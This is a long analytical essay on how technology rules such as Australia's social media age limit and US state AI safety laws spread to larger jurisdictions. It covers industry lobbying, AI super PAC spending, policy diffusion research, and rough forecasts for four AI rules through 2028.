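In November 2024 Google objected to the speed of the Australian age-limit bill more than to its aim. JURIST's *Google and Meta urge Australia to postpone bill banning social media* (2024) quotes Google's complaint that the "rushed approach" left too little time for consultation. The criticism was fair, and almost everyone who wrote to the Senate committee shared it. By December 2025 the main platforms had committed to comply with the age limit.

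Asking for more time was less persuasive in Europe, because many governments there already wanted a rule. Meta's *Supporting an EU-Wide Digital Majority Age for Teens* (2025), published five months before Australia's limit took effect, accepted a common age below which teenagers would need a parent's permission, but said this was "not an endorsement of government mandated social media bans". According to Brussels Signal (2026), Meta was advertising app-store checks to European policymakers in June 2026, the day after Britain announced its ban. The company had been proposing these checks since the South Australian bill, but in Europe it presented them as an alternative to copying Australia.

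### The minister's reply

In June 2026 a British television presenter asked Wells about children evading the ban. She replied that the sceptics "and their allies in big tech" wanted to cast doubt on Australia's experiment so that nobody else would try it. Statements by CCIA and Meta support her claim about the companies' motive, since both warn that other countries may copy Australian laws.

But many critics with no stake in a platform have raised the same doubts. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian civil liberties group, called the Senate's inquiry a "sham consultation" in its *Submission* (2024). More than 140 Australian experts in technology and child welfare told the prime minister that a ban was "too blunt an instrument". Even Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner who enforces the law, told the *Herald* that she had not been keen on it at first, and compared enforcing it to trying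 to "fence the ocean". But she shares Wells's suspicion of the companies, and has said they don't want the experiment to go well because it would then become the norm.

Companies and independent critics often want different alternatives to a ban. In September 2026 more than 130 groups and experts, including Amnesty International and 5Rights, called on the EU to restrain platforms instead of children, according to AFP's *Rein in social media not children, say over 130 groups, experts* (2026). Meta, by contrast, wanted app stores and parents to do more. CCIA called for safer design, but through better default settings and voluntary parental controls. It also cited the 140 experts, so companies can use independent criticism to oppose a law without accepting the stricter rules that many of the critics want.

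### AI laws and the 2026 elections

AI companies also cite competition with China when they argue against a patchwork of state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI laws, arguing that these could weaken American competitiveness and would be hard to enforce against Chinese developers. The concern is reasonable for a rule that delays American models but doesn't affect Chinese ones. It is much less convincing for a disclosure law like California's SB 53, which has shown little sign of slowing American models.

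Not every company opposes these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Governor Newsom signed it, but said it would have preferred a federal law. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the bill would require little new work from it while holding competitors to similar rules.

In 2026 the disagreement moved into elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Two other groups spent money on California's legislature.

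| Group | Main or notable donors | Notable spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, at least $25 million | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores in a New York primary | Bores lost |
| Public First | Donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
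| Grow California | Cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and investor Tim Draper | $24 million on state legislative races | Almost all its candidates won |
| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | $17 million on state legislative races | Almost all its candidates won |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

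Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, so the spending against him could have deterred other state legislators from writing similar laws, but whether it did is uncertain. Micah Lasher, who won the June primary, also campaigned on AI safety, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law a few weeks later.

The general election went badly for Leading the Future. It and an allied group spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve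 competitive races called by the next morning. Her figures include cryptocurrency companies' spending, so they do not measure the AI industry's record alone.

Technology money had more success in California, where much of it helped moderate Democrats beat more left-wing Democrats. In one state assembly primary, special interests, mainly Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen, spent $9.2 million to promote Mark Pulido and attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*). Pulido won the seat. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* attributes most of the victories to supporting Democrats in safe districts, so the victories are weak evidence that voters accepted the industry's arguments.

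In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculate that technology interests provided at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in California's legislative races. They also report that Meta had spent a record sum on lobbying the state the year before. Influence in California could matter beyond the state, because other states and members of Congress have copied its AI law. But the new legislators have not yet voted on any AI bills, so it is too early to know what the companies gained.

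### What the arguments changed

The effect of these arguments is hard to measure because companies often argue, lobby and sue at the same time. Some rules also failed for reasons that had little to do with persuasion. France's Constitutional Council struck down the country's age limit, but President Emmanuel Macron still asked for a European ban for under-15s, according to FW.MEDIA's *Mineurs et réseaux sociaux* (2026). Canada dropped its digital services tax because the United States had broken off trade talks.

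Age limits have spread despite the argument that they don't work. The European Commission proposed its own version after Australia's poor early results were public. Australians also still support their ban. Swan and Gossling cite a survey by the data firm Pureprofile in which 76% supported it, up from 73% before it began.

There is better evidence that criticism changed what laws contain. The Senate committee heard objections about privacy and recommended that Australia bar platforms from requiring government identity documents. Parliament added that protection. Privacy groups and politicians had also raised the issue, so the companies were not solely responsible for the change.

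Meta's campaign for app-store checks has had clearer success in the United States, where four states have passed such laws. But legislators there had a separate reason to regulate app stores, because courts had blocked several laws aimed at social media companies.

The KIDS Act's parent-managed mini accounts resemble Meta's proposals, but the European Parliament had already called for parental consent from age 13. The Act's ban for younger children and its design rules also go well beyond what Meta proposed.

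Companies probably had more influence over which AI bill other states copied than over whether states legislated at all. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, although their opposition may not have been decisive. New York and Illinois copied the milder SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

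## What predicts whether a larger jurisdiction follows

Company lobbying is only one factor that might decide whether a larger jurisdiction copies a smaller one. Political scientists have tested many others, mostly on American states and cities, which are numerous enough for statistical analysis and choose from similar policies. They have found little support for the idea that a pioneer has to be large to be copied. Interest groups, party control and the follower's own legislature seem to matter more than the pioneer's size.

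### Which states lead

The research began with Jack Walker, a political scientist who ran an internship programme in Michigan's state capital. Baumgartner's *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States* (2006), an essay on Walker's article of the same name, recounts that Walker noticed how often lawmakers asked officials whether other states had set precedents. Walker's 1969 article scored the states on how early they had adopted 88 policies.

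Walker scored states on how early they adopted policies. *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited* (Boehmke and Skinner, 2012) explains that the first state to adopt a policy gets 1 and the last gets 0. If the first acted in 1950 and the last in 1970, a state that acted in 1955 gets 0.75. Walker averaged each state's scores and found that larger and richer states tended to lead, with New York at the top and Mississippi at the bottom. If larger jurisdictions usually adopted first, few rules would have the chance to spread to them from smaller ones.

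More recent evidence suggests that small states can also be early adopters. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) tracks 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s. California was most often among the first to adopt a policy, but Connecticut was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. Neither population nor income reliably predicted which states went first or which followed faster.

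Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states already had it. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had it, and in the 2010s this had about one and a half times the effect of adoption by nearby states. The technology laws fit this pattern. All but one of the 27 states that require age checks for pornography voted for Trump in 2024, and Democrats govern the three states with laws on frontier developers. But DellaVigna and Kim found no such effect between states with divided governments, and the federal government will be divided from January 2027.

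### Counting the states that could have followed

Most later studies use event history analysis, which estimates how likely a state without a law is to adopt it in a given year. A state drops out of the data once it adopts the law, so a state that never adopts it counts as a non-adopter every year.

Suppose ten states could adopt a law, and a researcher suspects that they copy their neighbours.

| Year | States without the law that have an adopting neighbour | How many of them adopt | States without the law or an adopting neighbour | How many of them adopt |
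|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 18 | 2 |

States with an adopting neighbour acted on 3 of 8 occasions (38%), and the others on 2 of 18 (11%). Researchers usually report odds, which were 3 to 5 for states with an adopting neighbour and 2 to 16 for the others, or almost five times as high. The difference could have a common cause, since neighbouring states have similar voters and problems. Researchers therefore adjust for other facts about each state, such as its income and politics, and check how much of the difference remains, but they can't adjust for anything they haven't measured.

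### Snowballs and pressure valves

Shipan and Volden (2006) used this method in *Bottom-Up Federalism* to test whether smoking laws spread from cities to states. They studied all 50 states and every city of more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of loose cigarettes, which are easier for teenagers to buy than packs.

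A city's law might make a state law more likely by showing that the rule is popular and workable. It might also make one less likely, because the people who most wanted the rule now have it and stop campaigning. Shipan and Volden call the first a snowball effect and the second a pressure valve. Across all states, city laws made no clear difference to whether the state passed a law, apparently because the two effects cancelled out.

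The difference appeared when they separated professional legislatures, which have well-paid members, large staffs and long sessions, from part-time ones. The table gives their estimates of the chance that a state would restrict smoking in restaurants in a given year.

| Legislators' annual salary | No city residents covered by local laws | Half the state's population covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
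| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

The effect of city laws on the chance of a state law also depended on the strength of health lobbies, but the evidence was clear only for the rule on cigarette packs. Extending city laws to another 10% of the population raised the odds of a state law by about 16% where health groups were among the state's ten most influential lobbies, but lowered the odds by 56% where they were not in the top 20.

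A smaller jurisdiction's rule can relieve pressure on a larger one to act only if the smaller jurisdiction is part of the larger one. Australia's age limit protects no European children, so it can't satisfy European parents. California's AI law might relieve pressure on Congress, because people in every state can read the safety frameworks it requires. The European Parliament, the US Congress and California's legislature are all highly professional, which should make them more likely to follow smaller jurisdictions.

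Shipan and Volden found that a state was generally no more likely to pass a law after its largest city had adopted one. Their main measure was the share of the state's population under local laws, so many small cities could count for as much as one large city.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) examined copying among the 675 largest American cities. A city of 50,000 people had 59% higher odds of adopting a smoking law if the nearest larger city already had one. For a city of 500,000, the increase was 34%, and at about 1.2 million it disappeared. The effect also fell by almost half within two years.

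Rules therefore spread by imitation mostly from large places to small ones, and a small pioneer can't rely on prestige. But larger cities responded more strongly to how widely other cities had adopted a law. Each additional 1% of the state's population covered by such a law raised the odds of adoption by 4.7% in a city of 500,000 and by 3.2% in a city of 50,000. Shipan and Volden interpret this as learning, although they didn't directly measure whether each city's law had worked. Larger cities were also less afraid of losing business to neighbours without the rule, and larger countries may have the same advantage.

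### From the states to Washington

How laws reach the national level is harder to study because each country has only one national government. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, instead compared 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which later became national through Congress, the courts or the president.

The statistical models used 40 facts about each policy, including its subject and whether the state that started it was among the most populous or richest. The better model predicted whether a policy would become national with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing that it would stay in the states. The number of states that had a policy when it became national was spread almost evenly between 1 and 49. So it is unsurprising that age checks on pornography have reached 27 states without a federal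 law, while AI laws in three states already have a serious counterpart in Congress.

Connor and Clauset had more success predicting dates of national adoption from how fast a policy was spreading, but they tested this on only two policies whose dates they already knew. Their fullest models also gave even odds that recreational marijuana would be legalised nationally by 2023, and the same odds for a national "stand your ground" law on self-defence. Neither happened by the end of that year. Two misses at even odds don't refute the method, but they are a reason not to forecast what Congress will do from how fast states adopt a policy.

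### Voters, officials and the policy itself

Voters can give politicians a reason to copy a foreign law. *Diffusion through Democracy* (Linos 2011) found in survey experiments on family policy that even American voters changed their views after learning what other countries did. But voters hear mostly about large and nearby countries, so politicians gain more from copying those. *The democratic foundations of policy diffusion* (Linos 2013) extends the argument to health and employment laws and concludes that laws spread through domestic democracy more than through networks of experts.

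This should be a handicap for a small, distant pioneer. Australia partly overcame it because a dispute with Facebook or a ban on teenagers' accounts makes international news, while few people outside Illinois will hear about its audit clause. Foreign publicity can also backfire. In *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?*, Chiang, Kuo and colleagues gave people in Japan and Taiwan news about South Korea's trade agreement with China. They argue that such news makes some voters want to emulate the other country and others react against it, depending on whether they see it as a peer. A European politician can therefore cite Australia more safely than China, although both restrict children's internet use.

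Some policies are also easier to copy than others. The sociologist Everett Rogers proposed five features that affect how an innovation spreads, none of which depends on the size of the jurisdiction that adopts it first. The Center for the Study of Federalism lists them as relative advantage (whether the innovation improves on what people have), compatibility (whether it fits what they already do), complexity, trialability (whether it can start small) and observability (whether its results are visible). *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* applied these ideas to 27 criminal justice policies in American states between 1973 and 2002 and found that relative advantage, compatibility and complexity all affected adoption.

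Evidence that a policy works may matter most to people inclined to reject it. PoliSciData summarises experiments in which American city officials were less willing to learn from policies that conflicted with their ideology. Telling them the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, reduced their reluctance. Australia's results may therefore matter more to a sceptical government such as Estonia's than to supporters of an age limit.

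### The seven cases compared

The table compares the seven cases on nine factors. Most entries are judgements about conditions when larger jurisdictions were deciding whether to follow. The last row gives the highest stage on the ladder of adoption that a similar rule has reached in a larger jurisdiction. The last column covers only laws on frontier developers, because Colorado's law on automated decisions had a very different history.

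| | Payment for news | Age limit for social media | Age checks on pornography | Data protection | Digital services taxes | EU AI Act | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public demand | Weak, mostly from publishers | Strong | Strong in Republican states | Moderate | Moderate | Broad but vague | Growing |
| Who bears the cost | A few platforms | Platforms and their users | Adult sites and their users | Almost every organisation | Large platforms and their customers | Developers and many other businesses | A few developers |
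| Simple headline rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Fairly |
| Constitutional barriers | Few | High in the US, some in France | High until 2025 | Few | EU tax laws need unanimity | Few in the EU | Little tested |
| Believable threat to withdraw | Yes, from Meta | No | Yes, and sites left | Mostly no | No | Delayed launches | No |
| Foreign retaliation | Threatened | Little so far | None | Little | Severe | Threatened | None |
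| Separable product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes | Uses yes, models mostly no | No |
| Evidence of results before copying | Some payments | None, then poor | None | Little | Yes, on revenue | None | Little |
| Larger body that carries the rule | None | European Commission | None | Council of Europe, then the Commission | The Commission tried and failed | Weak | Members of Congress |
| Highest stage in a larger jurisdiction | Behaviour changed, in Canada only | Enacted in France but struck down; proposed in the EU and Britain | Behaviour changed, in larger states | Behaviour changed, across the EU | Discussed in Germany | Cited in debate; American developers follow parts of it | Proposed in Congress |

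Evidence that a rule works does not predict whether larger jurisdictions will copy it. Digital services taxes had the clearest results, because governments could count the revenue, but no larger economy copied France. Other states copied Louisiana's age checks when the law was only two months old, and the European Commission proposed an age limit weeks after poor results came in from Australia's.

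Companies' reactions gave ministers elsewhere quicker evidence of whether a similar law would embarrass them. Platforms complied with Australia's age limit, while Meta removed news in Canada.

A company's withdrawal deters a government only if voters would miss the service. Pornhub left most of the states that required age checks, and other states kept passing the same law because few legislators wanted to defend the site. Meta's removal of news in Canada hurt the publishers that the Online News Act was supposed to help.

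Rules seem to spread faster when fewer businesses have to pay to comply. The closest comparison is between Colorado's law on automated decisions and California's law on frontier developers, which came from Democratic states within 16 months of each other. Colorado's law covered many kinds of business and spread to no larger state. California's covers a handful of companies and has a stricter counterpart in Congress. But California's law was also milder and came from a much larger state, so the number of businesses paying may not fully explain the difference. Data protection rules impose costs on many businesses and have still spread, though slowly.

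In Europe, the most important factor was whether a larger body could turn national rules into a common law. Diverging national rules gave the European Commission a reason to act on both data protection and age limits. But the larger body also needs a workable way to pass the law, and the Commission lacked one for its digital services tax. Australia's rule on payment for news created no barrier inside a larger union, so no larger body needed to harmonise it.

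Constitutional barriers more often changed a rule than stopped it. California's legislators began with Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s and ended with limits on addictive features. How easily companies can treat jurisdictions differently has little effect on whether legislatures copy a rule, since pornography sites can easily treat each state differently and 27 states have the rule anyway. It does affect whether companies apply a rule where the law doesn't require it, which happened most with data protection and AI safety frameworks. A simple headline helped rules spread quickly between legislatures, but data protection spread furthest without one.

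Foreign retaliation mattered most where the follower depended heavily on the American market or had not yet collected any revenue. An American state that copies another does not face it, which gives California a large advantage over Australia as a pioneer, apart from any difference in size.

These comparisons have serious limits. Nine factors that are either present or absent can combine in 512 ways, but there are only seven cases, so several explanations fit equally well. The cases are also linked. Many involve the same companies, the Commission applied what it had learned from data protection to AI, and American tariff threats cover taxes, news payments and EU platform rules together. All seven cases are famous, a problem Connor and Clauset warn about. In their data, the features that seemed to explain successful policies appeared just as often in failures. Rules that are still spreading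 offer a fairer test, because it is easy to see a factor as decisive once the outcome is known.

### Four AI rules

The expectations below run to the end of 2028. The probabilities are rough judgements based on the factors in the table, not the output of a statistical model.

#### Age limits on companion chatbots

This rule has most of the advantages of the social media age limit. Parents are worried, the rule fits in a simple headline, and few companies would lose users. The idea already appears in the EU KIDS Act, which would switch off AI companions for minors by default across 27 countries. In the United States, senators from both parties introduced a bill in October 2025 to bar minors from AI companions.

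The main obstacles are the difficulty of defining a companion chatbot and the First Amendment. A general chatbot can become a companion if a lonely teenager uses it as one, so legislators must either cover almost every chatbot or leave an obvious gap. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat it as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, but higher courts could disagree.

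There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that the EU or the US Congress will enact a rule that keeps minors from AI companions, at least by default. The EU is more likely to do so than Congress. American states will probably prefer limits on design and sexual content to a complete ban. Companies can check ages country by country, so the rule will spread mainly through legislation unless lawsuits lead more of them to restrict minors' access worldwide, as Character.AI did.

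This expectation would be wrong if the final KIDS Act left out companions, or if it was still being negotiated at the end of 2028 and Congress had not acted either. Even if the rule passes, it will be hard to attribute it to California's or Australia's example, because all of these rules are probably responses to the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots.

#### Published safety frameworks

Large developers already publish these frameworks and have little reason to write a different one for each jurisdiction. Few companies bear the cost of the requirement, none has credibly threatened to leave California over it, and some support it. The rule has therefore spread through company practice, and this will very probably continue.

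A federal law is much less certain, with perhaps an even chance of passing by the end of 2028. Congress has a bipartisan text that borrows from the states, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president wants light regulation. Existing disclosure could also reduce the pressure for a federal law, since Congress has less reason to require documents that everyone can already read. But developers want one federal law to replace several state laws, which makes passage more likely. If Congress does pass a general law on frontier developers, it will very likely require published frameworks, because they burden developers least.

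This reasoning would prove wrong if a federal law overrode the states without requiring a published framework, or if several leading developers stopped publishing frameworks or published them only where a law applied. Courts could also strike down the state laws for forcing companies to speak. Even if the frameworks survived, that would not show that they make models safer, since xAI has complied with a very general one.

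#### Independent audits

Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028, and members of Congress copied the idea before any audits had taken place. The requirement is easy to understand because companies already have their accounts audited. The cost falls on few developers, and audit firms have a reason to lobby for the rule elsewhere because it would bring them business.

There is perhaps a three-in-five chance that California, New York or Congress, all of which govern larger economies than Illinois, will enact an audit requirement by the end of 2028. State legislatures have already copied one another's text on this subject. But the version that spreads will probably let developers choose their auditors, as Illinois does, because developers will resist that version least.

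The biggest risk to this forecast is preemption. Among the cities that Shipan and Volden studied, a state law forbidding local smoking rules cut a city's odds of adopting one by 94%. A federal law could similarly make states less likely to require audits, either by imposing its own audit duty or by keeping the idea from spreading beyond Illinois.

The forecast would be wrong if none of the three had enacted an audit requirement by the deadline. Early results could also test the claim that evidence matters little. If the first Illinois audits found serious problems and other legislatures acted within months, citing those findings, evidence would have mattered more for audits than it did in most of the seven cases.

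#### Payment for training data

A rule making AI companies pay for the text, music and images they train on looks most like the rules making platforms pay for news. Publishers and artists want it much more than voters do, the companies that would pay are mostly American, and the United States is likely to object. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that includes such a rule, and an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence with royalties in December 2025.

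If a law requires payment only for training inside the country, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere, but if the law covers any model sold there, the developer has to pay or leave the market. India or the EU could demand this more easily than Australia could, because their markets are larger. But a government that tried it would risk losing tools its own businesses use, which is a more serious threat than losing news on Facebook.

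There is perhaps a one in ten chance that the EU or the United States will require general payment for training data by the end of 2028. Private licences and court settlements are much more likely to spread. In 2025, Anthropic agreed under existing law to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. As with payments for news, companies have a reason to pay the owners most able to sue or lobby them, which leaves smaller owners with little.

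This expectation would be wrong if either place passed a law that made developers pay for training on published work, whether or not they had negotiated a licence. If Brazil or India passed a law that collected money from developers without driving the main ones away, that would be an early sign that it might be wrong, because larger governments would see that the companies were willing to stay.
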